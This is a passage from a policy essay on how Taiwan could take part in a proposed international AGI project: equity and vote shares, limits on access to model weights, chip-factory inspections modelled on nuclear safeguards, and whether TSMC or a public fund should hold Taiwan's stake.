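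Taiwan would also need reserved equity in the project, because of a problem that does not arise in the WTO. Only 23 per cent of the project is for sale, and China could afford to buy that entire share, leaving Taiwan a member with almost no votes. Selling China at most 18 per cent and reserving 5 per cent for Taiwan would prevent this.

China would have less power than its 18 per cent of the votes suggests. Even with Taiwan's 5 per cent and the 10 per cent for countries in good standing, it could not stop the founders if they all agreed. That makes China's membership safer for the founders, but it also gives Beijing a reason to ask for better terms. If it does, the founders should guard against trading away Taiwan's vote, because they would lose little by doing so.

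Every member that is not a founder, including China and Taiwan, could be barred from holding a piece of the key or seeing the model weights. Taipei could defend this at home as equal treatment, which would be hard if the rule applied only to Taiwan. The project would also learn a good deal about Taiwan's chip factories, so Chinese officials on its board or staff should not see the factories' production data.

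A visa problem can keep a voting member out of a meeting, as it did when Taiwan missed the WTO's conference in Cameroon. The project should therefore meet where Taiwan's delegates can enter, and let delegates vote remotely if a host country turns them away.

Taiwan's place could also end when the treaty does. Forethought designed the draft as an interim arrangement, which governments must replace within five years of AGI or by 2045, whichever comes sooner. Intelsat's members also agreed to replace their interim arrangement, and when they did, they capped the American vote share at 40 per cent, as Forethought notes. A second negotiation could treat latecomers more generously, but China would take part and could make Taiwan's removal a condition of signing. The first treaty should provide that everyone who is a member on its last day automatically becomes a member under the next treaty.

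### Inspectors in Taiwan's chip factories

Governments might agree to limit the training of large models without building anything together. Under the limit in Forethought's draft, members would need approval to train a model with more than 10^27 arithmetic operations, and would have to accept oversight. To enforce such a limit, inspectors would want to know who has the chips, and the obvious place to start counting them is the factories in Taiwan.

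Taiwan's own authorities would have to sign any agreement on inspections there, because Beijing can't give inspectors access to factories in Taiwan. Negotiators of a treaty between Washington and Beijing might still be tempted to settle the inspections without Taipei, as the WHO did with its 2005 memorandum. The nuclear safeguards agreement that Taipei signed with the IAEA and Washington is a better model. That agreement uses the name "Republic of China", which a new one could not do. An exchange of letters between the inspectorate and a Taiwanese regulator, like the one that extended the IAEA's powers in 1998, would attract less attention.

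An inspection system for chips could borrow some of the nuclear procedure too. The factory would report each batch of finished chips above a set performance level, with serial numbers. Inspectors would compare these reports with their own counts at the packaging plant and with the shipping records. The importing country would then confirm what had arrived, and any difference would lead to questions. Taiwan could supply only the beginning of this record, since most of the chips go into data centres elsewhere. The count in Taiwan would be of little use unless the importing countries also accepted inspectors.

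Chipmakers have more commercial secrets to protect from inspectors than reactor operators do. Inspectors who counted both the silicon wafers entering a production line and the working chips leaving it could calculate the yield, which would be valuable to competitors. If they counted only finished chips, a factory could divert some before the count. A compromise would be to keep the wafer figures on site, where inspectors could check them without taking copies. Taiwan should also be able to refuse individual inspectors, as governments can under nuclear safeguards, and it would certainly refuse Chinese nationals.

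Taiwan has duties in the IAEA but no vote, and similar terms may give it too little in an AI project. Nuclear inspectors could do without Taiwan if they had to, since it has only a few of the world's reactors, but a count of advanced chips that left out Taiwan would miss most of them. Taipei could reasonably ask for a say in the inspection rules, an advance look at findings about its factories, and binding arbitration of disputes. Beijing would find the say in the rules hardest to accept. It might tolerate the rest, because it would also learn from inspections in Taiwan how many chips its rivals were getting.

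The parties could make the arrangement hard to end by copying two features of the nuclear agreement. Chips already on the register, like plutonium under that agreement, would stay under inspection even if one party withdrew. American inspectors would take over if the international inspectors had to stop.

### TSMC as the member

The founders could try to avoid the question of Taiwan's status by admitting TSMC instead, which would not require anyone to recognise Taiwan as a state. Forethought's treaty text invites companies worth more than a trillion dollars to buy equity, and TSMC easily qualifies. Beijing already deals with TSMC, which runs factories in Nanjing and Shanghai. TSMC could also promise a reliable supply of chips, which is what the founders most want from Taiwan.

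But under the draft, a company gets a share of the profits without a vote or a seat on the board. If TSMC bought a 5 per cent stake in Taiwan's place, and non-voting shares were left out of the count, the founders' share of the vote would rise from 67 to 70.5 per cent. The project would gain Taiwan's factories, but the founders could more easily ignore everyone else.

Giving TSMC a vote would not fix this, because the company doesn't represent Taiwan. Foreign investors own most of its shares, and the Taiwanese government owns only about 6 per cent. TSMC cannot change export law, let inspectors into another firm's factory or stop someone else in Taiwan from training a forbidden model. It would also have a conflict of interest, because it would be voting on how many chips the project should buy from it.

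Intelsat used companies in a more promising way. Only states could be parties to its main agreement, but each could name a public or private body to sign a second, commercial agreement and hold the state's investment. The United States named COMSAT, a private company with shareholders. The American government stayed responsible. It signed the main agreement, the president appointed three of COMSAT's 15 directors, and a federal commission regulated the company's prices.

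An AGI project could adapt this by letting Taiwan's authorities accept the political duties in a separate text and name a body to hold the shares. A public investment fund would suit this better than TSMC, because it would answer to the government whose promises it was backing. TSMC could still sign a supply contract. Taipei would be wise to agree its own terms with the project before TSMC did, since the project would have much less reason to offer Taiwan a vote once it had a contract for chips.
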